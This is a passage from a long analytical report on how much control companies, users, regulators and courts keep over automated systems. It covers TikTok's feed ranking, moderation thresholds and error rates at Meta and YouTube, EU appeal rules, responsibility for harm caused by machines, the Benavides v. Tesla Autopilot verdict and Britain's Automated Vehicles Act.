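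The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' stated preferences. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission also considered TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective at reducing harmful recommendations. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". They are preliminary, and TikTok can respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6 percent of its annual revenue.

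There is a good case for the Commission's remedy, because viewing time doesn't show whether a depressed person who watches a sad video to the end wants another ten. But many people scroll without pressing a button, so a feed that ignored viewing time would have little information about them. It would also have to rely more on likes and comments, as Facebook did in 2018. TikTok could try the change on a random group of users and ask them a month later how they felt about what they had seen, which would be better evidence than either side's predictions.

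### Can users simply leave?

Continued use of an app is weak evidence that people approve of it, and weaker evidence that they approve of how it ranks posts. Unlike a pedestrian near a driverless car, a user who dislikes a feed can close the app, and most people who keep coming back probably get something they value. But leaving alone means losing touch with people who stay. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The same students would on average have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok together, and $10 for Instagram. Many of them apparently used the apps mainly because others did.

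A better defence is that most of these experiments found small effects. The Meta study found no significant difference in polarisation between people given a chronological feed for three months and those who kept the usual one, which counts against the view that feeds dictate people's politics. Family, work, news and existing loyalties also shape opinions, so changing one source of information may have little effect.

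However, these experiments cannot measure everything a ranking formula does. They change the feeds of a few thousand people while authors keep writing for everybody else. When Facebook changed its formula for all users, the Polish party said it changed what it published in response, and such a change would have affected people in both arms of any experiment. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as a teenager whose feed has filled with videos about extreme dieting.

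Whether people control their feed is a separate question from whether the feed affects their politics. If clicking "not interested" does little to change what someone sees, they lack control over their feed, even if nothing in it ever changes their vote. A feed that a person controls completely could still make their views more extreme.

### The control test for company, user and regulator

The table covers the ranking of posts. Companies' decisions to remove posts work differently.

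| Can they... | Company | User | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| set the goal? | Yes, by choosing the weights | Only by choosing another feed, if there is one | It can object to a goal, but the company designs the replacement |
| see what happens? | Behaviour in detail, but regret and changed beliefs only through research | Their own feed, but not what the ranking left out | Mostly through the company's data and reports |
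| judge it in time? | Quickly for clicks, slowly for harm | Often only after an hour of scrolling | Slowly; the TikTok inquiry had run for over two years |
| change the outcome? | Yes, for everyone at once | Reliably by muting or blocking, less so by other feedback | After an investigation, and subject to appeal |
| withdraw at a bearable cost? | Yes technically, but it may lose revenue | Yes, if the other feed is convenient and the choice lasts | It can require an alternative feed, but cannot run one |

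The company has by far the most control over the feed. It can change a ranking weight overnight, as X has done repeatedly since August, and run experiments that no outsider could. However, it controls only proxy measures, such as the number of replies. It can see replies rise within hours, but it may not detect a rise in the number of people who regret how they spent their evening unless it asks them.

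Users have more control than travellers searched at a border, since they can change some of what happens to them and can stop using the feed. They are least able to judge what the feed shows them. Unlike a driver, who can look up and see the road, they cannot see the thousands of posts that the ranking left out, or tell which of their own habits produced the posts they did see.

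## Content moderation at volumes people cannot review

Social media companies remove posts using much the same kind of prediction they use to rank them. People write the rules, but software applies them to almost every post. Staff see a sample of its decisions, a queue of doubtful cases and users' appeals.

### One post, from score to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a user posts a photograph of a protester bleeding from the head to condemn the police who hit them. A classifier estimates a 93 percent probability that the photograph breaks the rule against graphic violence. The company automatically removes posts that score above 90 percent and sends those between 60 and 90 percent to a moderator, so the photograph disappears within seconds. The user receives a notice naming the rule and offering an appeal. If the user appeals, a reviewer may recognise the photograph as news and restore it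 two days later, when the protest is over. If the removal threshold had been 95 percent, a moderator would have seen the photograph before any decision to remove it.

The choice of threshold determines how many harmless posts the company will delete to remove one more harmful one, while the written rule stays the same. Suppose 1 percent of a million posts break a rule. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, so it removes 9,500 posts correctly and 19,800 wrongly. The table uses invented figures to compare this threshold with two higher ones.

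| Removal threshold | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Violations left up | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,500 | 19,800 | 500 | 32% |
| Medium | 8,000 | 1,980 | 2,000 | 80% |
| High | 5,000 | 495 | 5,000 | 91% |

Moving from the low threshold to the medium one keeps about 12 more harmless posts up for each extra violation left up. Moving from medium to high keeps only one more harmless post up for every two extra violations. The low threshold therefore makes sense only if leaving up a violation is more than 12 times as bad as deleting a harmless post. That may be true of a video that recruits for a terrorist group, but hardly of a mild insult. Testing the classifier cannot determine how much worse one error is than the other, so whoever sets the threshold is making a policy decision.

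Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made such a choice in January 2025, when it limited its automated searches to severe violations, such as terrorism and drugs, and decided to review lesser ones only when users reported them. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that this might matter more than the other changes Meta announced that day, which included looser rules on what people may say about immigrants. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. It later said that it had halved its mistakes, but violent content, bullying and harassment had increased on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. This is the trade-off in the table, although Meta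 also changed some of its rules at the same time, so the new settings cannot explain all of these changes.

### How many reviewers it would take

At the low threshold, the classifier removes 29,300 of every million posts. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take 244 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts without breaks.

Meta's users produced hundreds of billions of items in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Even 200 billion would be over two billion a day, and reviewing each for 30 seconds would take more than two million people, so nobody could review every post. Checking only the removals would take far fewer people. Facebook recorded 184 million moderation decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025, or about a million a day, which roughly 1,040 people could check at the same speed. The real number would be higher because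 many of those decisions concerned whole accounts, which take longer to assess. A company of Meta's size could still review a large share of its removals if it were willing to pay for it.

Companies can instead estimate their error rate from a sample. If reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen removals and find 900 of them correct, the true share is probably between 88 and 92 percent. This takes little reviewing and monitors the software as a whole, but it doesn't identify mistakes among the removals nobody reviewed. A company also needs a separate sample for each language, because a low overall error rate can hide a very high one in a language few users speak. Estimating how many violations the software misses takes much larger samples. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 1,000 contains about one violation.

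Estimates from the sample also depend on the people or models that label it. Meta's measurements showed more nudity and harassment in late 2025, which Meta attributed largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure how common violations are, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the model that checks the sample misclassifies the same slang as the model that removes posts, the sample will not reveal the problem.

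### YouTube's reviewers go home

The pandemic suddenly left YouTube without many of its reviewers in 2020. Its software normally flagged videos for people to assess, and each quarter those people found millions of the flagged videos harmless. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either remove only what its remaining staff had time to check or let the software remove many videos without review. It chose the second option, knowing that this would delete some harmless videos. It accepted an especially low level of accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

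The table combines removal figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* with appeal figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
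| Videos restored on appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals succeeded twice as often after the change, which is good evidence that removals had become less accurate. But the share of removals that people appealed hardly moved, so anyone watching only that share would have seen little effect.

The number of videos wrongly removed in the second quarter is unknown. If every restored video was harmless, it was at least about 161,000, or 1.4 percent of all removals. If unappealed videos were harmless as often as appealed ones, it was about 5.6 million. The actual number is probably well below 5.6 million, because spammers and people who know they have broken a rule have less reason to appeal.

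YouTube's experience does not isolate the effect of automation, because the company lost reviewers, accepted lower accuracy and put extra staff on appeals during the same period. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdowns. But YouTube stayed in control of the change. It knew which kind of mistake it was choosing and measured some of the results. When nobody had reviewed a removal, it usually withheld strikes, the penalties that can cost users their channels. As reviewers returned, it assigned them to the areas where it thought they would have the greatest effect. Uploaders had no say until after their videos were removed.

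Facebook and Instagram users had even less recourse. The digital rights group EFF reported that users received notices warning that the company might not consider their appeals. In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook recorded very few appeals and Instagram recorded none, so Instagram could not restore any wrongly removed content on appeal.

### What platforms report in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that restrict a post or account to give the user a reason and to send a record of each decision to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million of these records, from eight platforms in the second half of 2025, with the summary reports the platforms published for the same period.

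TikTok recorded 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. X recorded almost none as automated but said it had made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Facebook and Instagram labeled no decisions in the database as fully automated, although they described extensive automation in their reports. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database contained only about 170,000.

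The records are too inconsistent to show reliably what share of moderation in Europe is automated. Even if they were consistent, an average for the entire database would be misleading, because products removed from Google Shopping make up much of it, as Maynard notes in *DSA Transparency Database*.

Platforms must report how well their automated systems perform. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave a post alone. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and recall is the share of violations that the system catches.

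| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user videos) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of videos, about 1.1 percent broke a rule, and software that never flagged anything would have been 98.9 percent accurate too. TikTok's figures are consistent only if about 96 percent of its test posts broke a rule, so TikTok apparently tested its system on posts already suspected of breaking one. YouTube's higher accuracy therefore does not show that its moderation is better than TikTok's.

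Facebook's figures resemble those for the high threshold in the earlier example, with few wrong removals and about half of all violations missed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives lower worldwide figures for precision, about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram by mid-2026. The figures may differ because the European ones cover only automated systems. If Facebook makes a million decisions a day in the EU, 96 percent precision would mean 40,000 daily mistakes and 91 percent would mean 90,000.

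Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of everything people post, which is a fair answer to someone who thinks it deletes posts at random. But most of what people post, such as holiday photos and birthday greetings, is material no moderator would consider removing. About one removal in ten is a mistake, and that figure is more relevant to someone whose post has been removed.

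### Replacing the reviewers

TikTok has cut moderation staff as its software has taken over more removals. When it planned cuts in Britain in October 2024, it said automated technology removed 80 percent of the content it took down for breaking its rules (TBIJ, *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). When it planned more British cuts in 2025, the figure was over 85 percent (The Express Tribune). TikTok also planned to replace its 150 moderators in Berlin with AI and contract workers (The Guardian, *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI*, 2025). Some of the work in both countries was therefore going to other people, who may be paid less or know less about local politics.

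In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI for moderation and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It promised to introduce each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and to keep people for the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), large language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review by June, and Meta intended them to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the main aim was to save money for Meta's AI investments, but Meta denied this.

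Meta says that in its tests the new models made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. That is a real improvement if the tests reflect everyday moderation, but the models could still do much worse than average in some languages.

In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's moderation software missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams had lost a third or half of their staff. One said it had become much harder for users to reach anyone able to help. Employees who fear for their jobs have a reason to criticise the software, but they also see failures that Meta has little reason to publicise. Comparing the models with human reviewers in each language would do much to settle the disagreement. Meta publishes error rates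 for the EU's 24 official languages, but these don't compare the two, and they leave out Turkish and Arabic.

A monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). These counts are weak evidence that Meta's moderation software is the cause. They are tiny compared with Meta's total takedowns, and they may have risen partly because more people had heard of the group.

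Replacing reviewers could also make the software harder to improve. Meta trained its models partly on decisions people had made in appeals. In 2020 YouTube said human review was necessary to train and check its software. A company that dismisses most of its reviewers keeps their old decisions but gets fewer new ones, such as decisions about words that have since become slurs.

### The case for letting software decide

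Some material spreads too quickly for people to review it. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million blocked during upload. But recognising copies of a known video is much easier than judging a new post, so this success is little evidence of how well software handles satire.

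Software can also detect patterns that an individual reviewer would miss. Meta gives the example of someone logging in to an account from a new place, changing the password and editing the profile. Each step looks harmless, but together they suggest that the account has been stolen. Meta also says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. Even mediocre software may be an improvement for users whose language had no moderators.

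Software is also more consistent than human moderators, who may disagree with each other about the same post or, when tired, with their own earlier decisions. But software repeats its mistakes consistently too, so one fault can affect many more posts than the errors of one moderator, which are limited to the posts that person reviews. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrong removals for what Meta called a very brief period.

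The most persuasive argument for automation is that it spares moderators from watching killings and child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. TikTok says it uses AI partly to reduce how much distressing material its moderators see. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that many of the people who helped train these systems, often to their own detriment, now seem likely to lose their jobs.

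This argument supports automating the review of the most gruesome material, where the rules are often clearest. It is a much weaker reason to automate decisions about political jokes or insults, which rarely traumatise anyone who reads them. Meta's stated plan is roughly to automate the first kind of review and keep people for the second, but the employees' complaints suggest that the cuts have gone further.

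### Do appeals give users control?

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge, about a decision to restrict their post or account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make the decisions "solely" by automated means. Platforms can still fully automate the original removal, so the law requires human involvement only in complaints, which are fewer than the original decisions.

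Human review is feasible for appeals. Users appealed 165 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Reading every appeal would have taken about 390 full-time staff across all the platforms at 30 seconds per appeal, or about 3,900 at five minutes.

But Article 20(6) does not clearly require anyone to read every complaint. "Supervision" could mean that a qualified person examines each case, or that a manager oversees software that proposes the answers. Under the second reading, staff could approve hundreds of answers an hour without looking at the posts, which would be quasi-automation at the stage meant to prevent it.

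Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions after users appealed, which was 30 percent of the decisions appealed. At that rate, appealing is worth the effort for someone who thinks a platform has made a mistake. The share of all decisions that were wrong may be lower than 30 percent, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case.

Appeals correct only a small share of mistakes when few people use them. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If users appeal 3 percent of the removals, as they did on YouTube in 2020, and half of those appeals succeed, the platform restores 15 posts. Even if all 15 were wrongly removed, 85 other wrongly removed posts stay down. The people who posted them may have missed the notice, assumed that nobody would read an appeal, or decided that the post was too dated to defend, so the platform cannot treat the lack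 of an appeal as agreement with the removal.

An appeal is also weaker than a veto, because the post is removed before the appeal is decided. A two-day delay matters little for a recipe, but a protest announcement is much less useful if it is restored after the protest has taken place.

A user who loses an internal appeal to the platform can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the cases they closed. Users made about 41 million internal appeals across all platforms in an average half-year, so very few disputes reach these bodies.

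These bodies also depend on the platforms for evidence. The Appeals Centre, one of the largest, reports that in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms could not or would not provide the content it needed to review. It can then decide in the user's favour by default, without having seen the content.

### Platform, moderator and user

The table applies the control test to the removal of posts. The entries for the moderator assume a queue that allows about 30 seconds per post.

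| Can they... | Platform | Moderator | User whose post disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| set the goal? | Yes, through its rules and thresholds | No | No |
| see what happens? | Overall, if it takes good samples, but few individual cases | Only posts that the software or users send | Their own removal, but not the score or threshold |
| judge it in time? | Yes for error rates, rarely for individual posts | For clear cases, but often not for satire or unfamiliar slang | Only after the removal |
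| change the outcome? | Yes, for every post at once | For the post in front of them | By appealing, if the platform agrees |
| withdraw at a bearable cost? | Yes, while it has enough reviewers to take over | No | Only by leaving the platform |

The platform's control is statistical. It can allow up to 5 percent of its removals to be wrong and adjust its thresholds until a sample meets that limit, without anyone knowing which removals make up the 5 percent. This is reasonable for filtering spam but less so for moderating political speech, where the mistakes may fall mainly on one dialect or one side of a conflict and would barely change the error rate in an overall sample.

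The user who wrote a post usually knows best what it meant, but can explain it only after the platform removes the post, and the explanation helps only if a moderator has time to read it. A platform can raise its threshold for automatic removal within minutes so that more posts go to moderators first, but if it has already dismissed most of its moderators, those posts will wait in a longer queue.

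## Who answers for a decision made by a machine

When a machine's decision causes harm, nobody may seem to be responsible, or the blame may fall on someone who could hardly have prevented it. A user whose post is wrongly deleted can blame the platform, but may be unable to name anyone who decided to delete it. In an automated car, the driver is easy to identify but may have had little control over what happened.

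### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He assumed that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning in use follows rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot read. Neither can predict what it will do, so neither can fairly be blamed. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

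Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that an army can fight justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He then imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might choose badly. The commander is not responsible either, because the weapon chose the target and its choice did not follow from the commander's orders. The weapon cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Since nobody can be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control fully but are too young to be blamed.

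Both arguments depend on how precisely a person has to foresee a harm to be responsible for it. The owner of a savage dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but most people would still blame the owner for letting it loose. Sparrow's argument also assumes a weapon that makes its own choices in a strong sense, so it applies much less well to the Harpy drone, which dives onto radars that match a description a person gave it.

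### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators therefore thought the valve was shut, and much of the blame fell on them.

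After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Wagner suspects that drivers remain in self-driving cars partly to reassure the public and to ensure that a specific person is liable. He discusses a proposal to give drivers more control to match that liability, through an "ethical knob" that would let them decide in advance how far the car should favour its occupants over other people. Drivers would then have made at least one of the decisions they answer for, but they would still be liable for faults that no setting affects, such as a camera that fails to recognise a lorry.

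### Answering for the decision to deploy

The usual reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody decided to use the machine. A commander who cannot predict each strike still chose to launch the weapon, and a company chose to sell the car. This reply works only if the commander or company had a fair chance to learn what the machine might do, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to ensure.

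The law does not always require much control to hold someone liable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that tort liability, the civil duty to compensate people for harm, may require only a fairly simple causal connection. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, and the capacity and opportunity to act differently. So there may be nobody to punish for an accident even when it is clear who should pay compensation. They also warn that blaming people who lacked the relevant control is unfair and may fail in court.

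Some philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap matters, or that it exists. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly. On their view, some deaths caused by a well-regulated weapon could be nobody's fault, as when a well-built bridge collapses in a freak flood. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) holds that moral responsibility is a practice flexible enough to accommodate new kinds of machine. That may be true of how people talk about blame, but it offers little to a bereaved family who want someone to explain the decision and change it.

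These replies are less convincing when many people each contributed a small part. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is about AI systems that pass tasks to one another, but it borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations. This is the range of instructions that people who accept an authority carry out without examining them. In a long chain, each participant may pass the task on without examining it. Something similar may have happened before the strike on the school in Minab, where the analyst, the staff who relied on Maven and the company that made it could each blame somebody else.

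Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter "liability firebreaks" for tasks whose effects cannot be undone. An army could apply the idea by requiring one named officer to vouch before each strike that the evidence is recent. But an officer without the time and staff to check it would become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

### Benavides v. Tesla

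On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026), the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

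Tesla usually settles such lawsuits or gets them dismissed (Fortune, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom threw out claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had adequately warned drivers. The plaintiffs criticised Tesla's design for letting drivers use Autopilot on that road, checking their attention through the steering wheel rather than with a camera, and limiting automatic braking to obstacles in the car's own lane.

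Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also said that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a comparable car with all the features they wanted. However, Cadillac had offered some of those features since 2017, in a system that monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped motorways.

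In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

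The table shows what Tesla would pay if the appeal court left the split of fault and the compensatory damages unchanged.

| Ruling on punitive damages | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld in full | $43 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Limited to three times Tesla's share | $43 million | $128 million | $170 million |
| Limited to Tesla's share | $43 million | $43 million | $85 million |
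| Struck out | $43 million | None | $43 million |

Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The $200 million is within that limit if the court multiplies the full $129 million, but not if it multiplies only Tesla's share. If the court does not reverse the verdict, Tesla and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want it to multiply only Tesla's share. Tesla also cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against the company on what Tesla calls a materially identical record. If the court accepts that argument, it could remove the punitive damages without changing the finding that Tesla was partly at fault.

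The jury found two parties at fault, so the verdict left no responsibility gap. McGee was also not a clear example of a moral crumple zone, because he could have kept his eyes on the road and was pressing the accelerator himself. But if Tesla's defence had succeeded, he would have borne all the blame, including for design choices that only Tesla could have made.

The case also shows why victims of an automated system may struggle to prove who was at fault, because the company that runs the software often holds the only detailed record of what the software did. Tesla told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. Electrek reports that the judge penalised the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations.

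The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more, which could discourage manufacturers from offering any. It also notes that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. This is a reasonable objection to the plaintiffs' argument about braking, but it is a weak objection to a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road.

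### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Great Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally with nobody watching the road. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is then responsible for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. According to the UK government, the person in the seat is the driver while the feature is off and a "user-in-charge" while it is on. A user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted if the car speeds or runs a red light, but still has duties such as keeping the car insured.

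If the company's cars drive badly, the authorities can fine it, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company does not simply take the driver's place in the criminal court, but withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. Injured people claim from the car's insurer under an earlier law from 2018, so they don't have to spend years proving that the software was defective, as the Benavides family did. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

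The handover is the part of this scheme most likely to treat someone unfairly. A car can issue a "transition demand", and the user-in-charge becomes legally responsible for the driving again when a set period runs out. If the period were 10 seconds but the person needed 30 to start driving adequately, they would be liable for 20 seconds before they could do so. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the UK government's call for evidence on the detailed rules, covers these demands in one chapter.

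The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot requires a driver to watch the road. Drivers of Level 2 cars in Britain keep their usual legal duties, so they need to know which kind of car they have. Rules restricting the marketing of driver assistance as self-driving take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

Most of the scheme has yet to start. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), full implementation, including authorisation, should come in the second half of 2027. The Act's provisions on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records, and a pilot programme began the same month. The government also consulted over the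 summer on ten draft safety principles, which it will use to decide whether to authorise a car. Until it authorises one, nobody can be a user-in-charge, and no court can test how the transfer of responsibility works.

### Weapons and platforms

An insurer can compensate someone hit by a car, but compensation does not satisfy the law of war. International criminal law punishes individuals, and it usually requires that they intended the crime or knew what would happen. Commanders can also be guilty if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them, but a weapon cannot commit a crime. If an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus in an area that a commander had good reason to believe contained only tanks, there may be no crime to convict anyone of.

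The state may still have to pay compensation when no individual is punished. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, though it did not admit liability and the navy had court-martialled nobody. An army can put an officer's name on every approval to show that someone is responsible for each attack. But an officer who has 20 seconds for each target can easily be blamed for a mistake they had little chance to prevent.

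When a social media platform's classifier removes a photograph of an injured protester, it may be impossible to find an individual who decided to remove it. One employee wrote the rule, others labelled the examples that trained the classifier, and another set the threshold, but none of them saw the photograph. This matters less than it would in war, because the company can answer for the removal and restore the post, and European law requires it to consider a complaint.

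Lawsuits give platforms little reason to make fewer mistakes. American law shields platforms from most claims over removals, and the harm to each user is usually too small to be worth suing over, even when the total is large. If Facebook wrongly removed 40,000 posts a day in the EU and each removal did €5 of harm, the total would be €73 million a year. Penalties for the moderation system as a whole are more useful, such as the €100,000 a day that a Dutch court threatened to impose on Meta.

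### What liability can change

Liability compensates people for a loss of control that has already happened. It can improve control over the next case if it falls on someone who can change the system and expects to pay more than the change would cost. Suppose a better driver-monitoring camera costs $100 per car and prevents one crash per 100,000 cars that would do $20 million of harm, which is $200 of harm per car. A manufacturer that expected to pay for all of the harm would install the camera, but one that expected to pay for a third of it would save only about $67 per car and would not.

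Punitive damages can make up the difference between what a manufacturer pays in compensation and the harm it causes, especially if many victims never sue. But if total damages are much larger than the harm, the manufacturer may withdraw a feature that prevents more crashes than it causes. The right amount depends on how many crashes the feature causes and prevents, which can't be determined from the available crash data for Level 2 systems.

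Making drivers liable does less to improve control. It gives them a reason to pay attention, but it doesn't change the car's design or make it easier to stay alert through long, uneventful periods. In the steering experiment by George and colleagues, participants felt highly responsible whether or not the system's design helped them react quickly.

Courts are also slow. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash. By then Tesla had strengthened Autopilot's checks on drivers through its 2023 recall, which followed an investigation by the safety regulator. British authorities could act faster under their new powers, because they will be able to suspend a car's authorisation without waiting for a jury to decide who was at fault.

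## Why delegated authority can be hard to take back

People who delegate a decision usually keep the right to take it back, but using that right tends to get harder. Staff forget how to do the work or lose their jobs, other systems come to rely on the automated one, and competitors gain on anyone who slows down.

Suppose a faulty program does £5 million more harm a year than the staff it replaced, and its owner plans three years ahead. In the first year, the staff have not yet left, and switching back to them would cost £4 million and prevent £15 million of harm, so the owner does it. If the owner instead waits six years, the staff have left and customers have built their own software around the program's instant answers. Switching back would now cost £40 million to prevent the same £15 million of harm, so the owner keeps the program, although the fault has not changed. Passive loss of control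 can happen this way even if everyone involved knows about the fault and nobody decided to make the arrangement permanent.

### Skills people stop using

The best-known recent measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and their doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

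A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, because the doctors probably left more growths in place. But the study doesn't establish that the doctors had lost skill, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. The clinics carried out almost 1,400 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so busier doctors may have missed more. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original rate. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the AI should have made up for most of it, so the patients or the workload probably changed too.

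Three months is also a short time for doctors who have each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may have kept it but searched less hard once they were used to the AI pointing things out. That would be easier to reverse than real forgetting, but it would harm patients just as much in the meantime. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the AI could distinguish between these explanations.

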